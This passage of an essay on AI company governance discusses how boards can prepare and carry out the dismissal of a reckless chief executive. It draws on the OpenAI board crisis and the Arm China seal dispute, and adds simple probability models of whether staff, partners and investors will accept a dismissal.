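Such a clause needs legal advice, because American antitrust authorities have prosecuted companies for agreeing not to hire each other's workers, and California is especially protective of people's freedom to change jobs. A narrow, temporary ban on recruiting a whole team, inside a genuine partnership, is more likely to survive a legal challenge than a general promise not to hire anyone.

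A stronger objection than legality is that employees can also use the threat of leaving together to resist a reckless leader, so a clause that protects the board from that threat protects the leader too. One remedy is to let the board waive the clause, so that a partner could still hire staff who walked out over safety with the directors' support. Only the board must have this power, because chief executives usually negotiate these contracts, and one who expected an attempt to remove them could trade the clause away for a discount on servers.

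The clause binds only those who sign it. A rival can still offer everyone a job, and the dismissed leader can start a new company.

#### Protection for people who report to the board

Ilya Sutskever sent his memo in a self-deleting email because he feared leaks. People with less standing have more to fear, and the law protects them only partly. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI developers to punish employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or someone with authority over them at the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly, except anyone a report accuses. At listed companies, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley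 Act protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, including internally.

These laws don't cover much of what worried OpenAI's directors. A chief executive who sets managers against each other, or tells two directors different stories, may be breaking no law and creating no catastrophic danger that anyone could prove. Companies can protect employees who report such conduct by contract. For example, they could promise that anyone dismissed within a year of reporting a concern to a director will keep their unvested shares unless the board approved the dismissal. An employee who expects to be dismissed could invent a complaint to gain this protection, so the board should remain free to approve a dismissal after investigating.

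Leaders can retaliate in subtler ways than dismissal. A researcher who loses a team or a computing budget has little evidence to show a court, and if only four people knew a fact, the leader can guess who passed it on. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing the names of those who made a decision, while an outside supervisor keeps the names of those who challenged it. They compare this to the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop the line without fear of punishment.

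A leader can gradually weaken almost any safeguard the company adopted voluntarily. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. A chief executive could not waive that requirement, but a committee full of the chief executive's friends would satisfy it and still fail most of the four tests of a counterweight.

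### The order of steps

Each step in a removal brings more people into the secret, so the order should put the steps that need fewest people first.

| Step | Who knows by the end of it | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Gather first-hand evidence | Some directors, their lawyers, a few witnesses | The main charge rests on one person or on hearsay |
| Check votes, notice periods and vacant seats | The same people | One changed mind would reverse the result |
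| Obtain the successor's consent | The successor | The successor won't defend the decision in public |
| Sound out the executives the company can't run without | One or two of them | They would leave, and nobody can cover their work |
| Vote | The full board | The lawyers doubt that the meeting is valid |
| Secure accounts and systems | A small technical team | None, because the leader will soon know |
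| Tell the leader, the other executives and the main partner | A few dozen people | None |
| Publish the reasons and meet the staff | Everyone | None |

After the vote, the directors have no good way to stop. If they hesitate then, the leader will know their plans and still be in office.

The successor should read the evidence, agree to the wording of the announcement and promise to stay for a fixed period, perhaps six months. Someone who accepts the job may still be unwilling to explain why the leader was removed, which is a much bigger commitment. Mira Murati agreed to run OpenAI but would not sign the board's second statement.

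Governance experts quoted in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) criticised the OpenAI board for not telling its chair or its investors that it was removing Altman. The criticism about the chair is partly unfair, because Greg Brockman was Altman's closest ally and would almost certainly have warned him. The criticism about investors is stronger, because the directors could have called Microsoft between the vote and the announcement, when a warning could no longer save Altman's job. In such a call, the board should inform the partner without asking permission, and find out whether it will keep working with the company under the successor. If the company is listed, the partner must also agree not to trade on the news.

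The experts also disliked the timing. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, told MacLellan that a Friday afternoon announcement deprived employees of the time and space to take in the change. It also gave Altman's supporters a weekend to organise before the new chief executive had a working day to answer questions. A Tuesday morning announcement, followed within the hour by an all-staff meeting, would avoid both problems.

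The published reasons should include at least one specific event that readers can check or that a named person will vouch for. If the board gives no such event, others will supply their own explanations. MacLellan reports that over the weekend after the dismissal, OpenAI told its employees that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or the company's safety practices, and blamed a "breakdown in communications". An employee who read that would think the directors had thrown the company into chaos over a misunderstanding.

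Giving specific reasons for a dismissal can expose a witness, and the dismissed leader can sue for defamation. Lawyers will usually advise saying as little as possible, and for most companies they are right. But their advice addresses the risk of a lawsuit, which the directors have to weigh against the risk that an unexplained dismissal will be reversed within days.

### Arm China, where the vote changed nothing

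The British chip designer Arm owned 49 percent of Arm China, which licensed Arm's designs to Chinese companies. Investors led by the Chinese fund Hopu held the rest. Caixin's *U.K. Chipmaker Arm in Boardroom Battle Over China Venture Control* (2020) reports that a whistleblower and several other employees complained about Allen Wu, Arm China's chair and chief executive. Arm investigated and accused him of hiding conflicts of interest. According to Caixin's sources, he had set up an investment fund without the board's knowledge.

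On 4 June 2020 the directors voted Wu out by seven votes to one. A Beijing law firm supervised the meeting, and the owners named two interim co-chief executives. The removal was far better prepared than OpenAI's. The board was nearly unanimous, the evidence came from several people, and Arm and Hopu were on the same side, but Wu still ran the company for almost two more years.

He could do so because he kept the company's seal, or chop. SemiAnalysis' *The Semiconductor Heist of the Century* explains that in China, whoever holds the seal can commit the company to contracts. Wu also remained the company's registered legal representative, and the seal let him block any change to that registration. A bank or customer that checked the official records would have found him listed as its legal representative.

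He also controlled the company's public statements. Arm China's WeChat account immediately announced that there had been "no personnel changes", according to EE Times China's *Arm China CEO* (2020). By late July he had reportedly hired security guards who kept the board's representatives out of the building (Manners, *Arm China asks Beijing government to intervene in row with Arm UK*, 2020). The board later told shareholders that he had dismissed executives he considered loyal to Arm's headquarters and put his own people in charge of finance, legal affairs and personnel.

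Wu controlled about 16 percent of the shares and went to court in Shenzhen to overturn the vote (Pan, *Battle for Arm China heats up as Softbank launches renewed attempt*). He also controlled the company he was suing, so he was in effect on both sides of the case. He argued that the directors had called the meeting improperly. A lawyer consulted by Caixin said that the chair should normally call a board meeting, but that a third of the directors can request one and go ahead if the chair doesn't respond. The directors probably had the law on their side, but they still could not get into the building.

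The Chinese authorities shifted the dispute in the board's favour in April 2022 by backing it. City AM's *Arm and Softbank move to oust renegade China boss* reported that the directors then had the documents they needed to get a new seal within days. They voted unanimously for two new co-chief executives, and the Shenzhen authorities registered one of them as legal representative, according to SoftBank's *Arm China Majority Shareholders Announce the Company’s Corporate Governance Issue*. Wu again refused to leave, as ITPro's *Arm China CEO refuses to step down despite being dismissed* reported, but he no longer had the registration that had protected him.

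Control of an American company doesn't depend on holding one stamp, and Arm China was caught up in a struggle between two governments over chips. A Delaware court would probably also have acted faster. But the Market Basket ruling came more than seven months after the directors dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas, and an AI company can lose its staff and secrets in much less time.

At an AI company, the equivalents of the seal are mostly passwords and permissions. Someone can approve payments, and someone else can lock every other administrator out of the cloud account. A few people can copy or delete the files that contain a trained model. Others control the staff mailing list and can decide whose version of events employees read first. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies set tiers of access to their most advanced internal AI systems, based on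 who needs them. This is mainly meant to reduce the risk that people lose control of such systems or that a company gains great power unnoticed, but a board could also use the access records to see who could shut it out.

No single person should be able to lock out everyone else, and at least one administrator should answer to the board in an emergency. Directors can test these arrangements during the yearly succession drill by trying to reach all the staff and freeze large payments within an hour. If they can't do this when everyone is cooperating, they won't be able to do it when a leader's allies are resisting.

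### Early signs that it is failing

Some bad news means little. Shares often fall on the first day, outsiders start petitions, and a few close allies of the leader resign. These signs are more serious:

- The successor avoids giving the reasons in public, or asks the board to "clarify" them.
- Heads of teams resign within hours, especially those with no personal tie to the leader.
- The company's own accounts or managers contradict the board.
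- The main partner praises the dismissed leader and says nothing about the new one.
- Staff circulate a letter that shows a running count of names.
- The dismissed leader's passwords still work after the announcement.
- A director starts private talks about the leader's return.

A director who privately discusses bringing the leader back does particular damage to the removal, because others soon hear of it and conclude that the decision is still open. OpenAI's directors were negotiating over Altman's return within two days of firing him, so anyone choosing sides had good reason to wait or to back him.

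The directors should therefore decide before the vote what would make them give way and what they would want in exchange. OpenAI's board got an investigation and a say in who joined the board, even from a weak position. If it had written down its terms in advance, it might have asked for more, such as keeping the chief executive off the board for a fixed number of years, and might have done so before 700 people had signed a letter.

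### Five groups that must all hold

Suppose a dismissal will last only if the directors, senior executives, staff, main partner and investors all accept it, or at least put up with it. If each group does so with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

A board that asked about each group separately and heard "probably" five times would still be twice as likely to fail as to succeed.

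The groups don't decide independently, however. They read the same announcement, judge the same successor and watch one another. To see what this does to the estimate, suppose the first day goes well with probability 0.7, and each group then holds with probability 0.95. If the day goes badly, each holds with probability only 0.45. Any one group's overall chance of holding is still 0.8, but the chance that all five hold becomes

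0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 0.55.

The chance that all five give way also rises, from about 0.03 percent to 1.5 percent. When groups move together, complete success and complete collapse both become more likely, and mixed results become less likely.

The improvement from 33 to 55 percent assumes that 0.8 is a group's chance of holding across good days and bad ones. It could instead be the chance that a group holds as long as all the others do. If any group that gives way then makes the rest give way too, the dismissal survives only when no group gives way first, and the chance of that is again 33 percent. The other 67 percent of the time, the board has all five groups against it.

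Directors are more likely to collect the second kind of figure. An executive who says in private that they would stay is probably picturing a company where most colleagues stay too. Directors would learn more by asking what the executive would do if half their team had signed a letter and the main partner had offered them a job.

Because the groups move together, improving the first day is also worth more effort than winning over any one group. In the example, raising the chance of a good first day from 70 to 85 percent raises the chance of success from 55 to 66 percent. If the groups were independent, raising the chance of winning over one of them from 80 to 90 percent would raise the chance of success only from 33 to 37 percent. These numbers are invented, and improving the first day may be harder than gaining one more ally. But a statement with evidence and a successor who can explain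 the decision affect all five groups at once.

### Removing the wrong leader

The arrangements that help a board remove a reckless leader also help it remove a careful one. A chief executive might hold back a profitable model for four months because the safety tests look bad, even though investors are furious and a rival is about to release something similar. If a successor is ready, staff would lose little from a change, and the company's partner can't offer them jobs, directors who want the model released can dismiss the chief executive and expect the dismissal to last. Without those arrangements, a loyal workforce might have kept the chief executive in the job.

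A higher voting threshold partly solves this problem if directors are more likely to agree on removing a bad leader than a careful one. Suppose each of seven directors independently supports a justified dismissal with probability 0.8 and an unjustified one with probability 0.55.

| Votes needed | Justified dismissals that pass | Unjustified dismissals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 97% | 61% |
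| 5 of 7 | 85% | 32% |
| 6 of 7 | 58% | 10% |

Raising the number of votes required from four to five blocks nearly half of the unjustified dismissals that would have passed, but also about one in eight of the justified ones. Requiring six would block too many of both. If one investor controls five seats, however, a five-vote threshold gives no protection, because those five directors will vote together. Under a five-vote rule at Anthropic, the four directors chosen by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could no longer dismiss the chief executive by themselves. A threshold that generally protects careful leaders could therefore prevent the directors most likely to act against a careless one from removing that leader on their own.

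A company can make its leader easier to dismiss on some grounds than on others. It could require four votes for dismissal on the listed safety and honesty grounds and five for any other reason, including poor results. It could also rule out dismissal for delaying a release on the safety committee's advice, and require the committee's consent to any dismissal in the six months after such a delay.

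Directors who want to remove a careful leader will then look for a ground they can use. They could allege "lack of candour" against almost any long-serving chief executive, since nearly all have at some point told the board less than it wanted to know. Requiring first-hand evidence and letting the safety committee read it before the vote would make a pretext harder to sustain. But a committee member who is friends with a reckless leader could then warn them a few days ahead.
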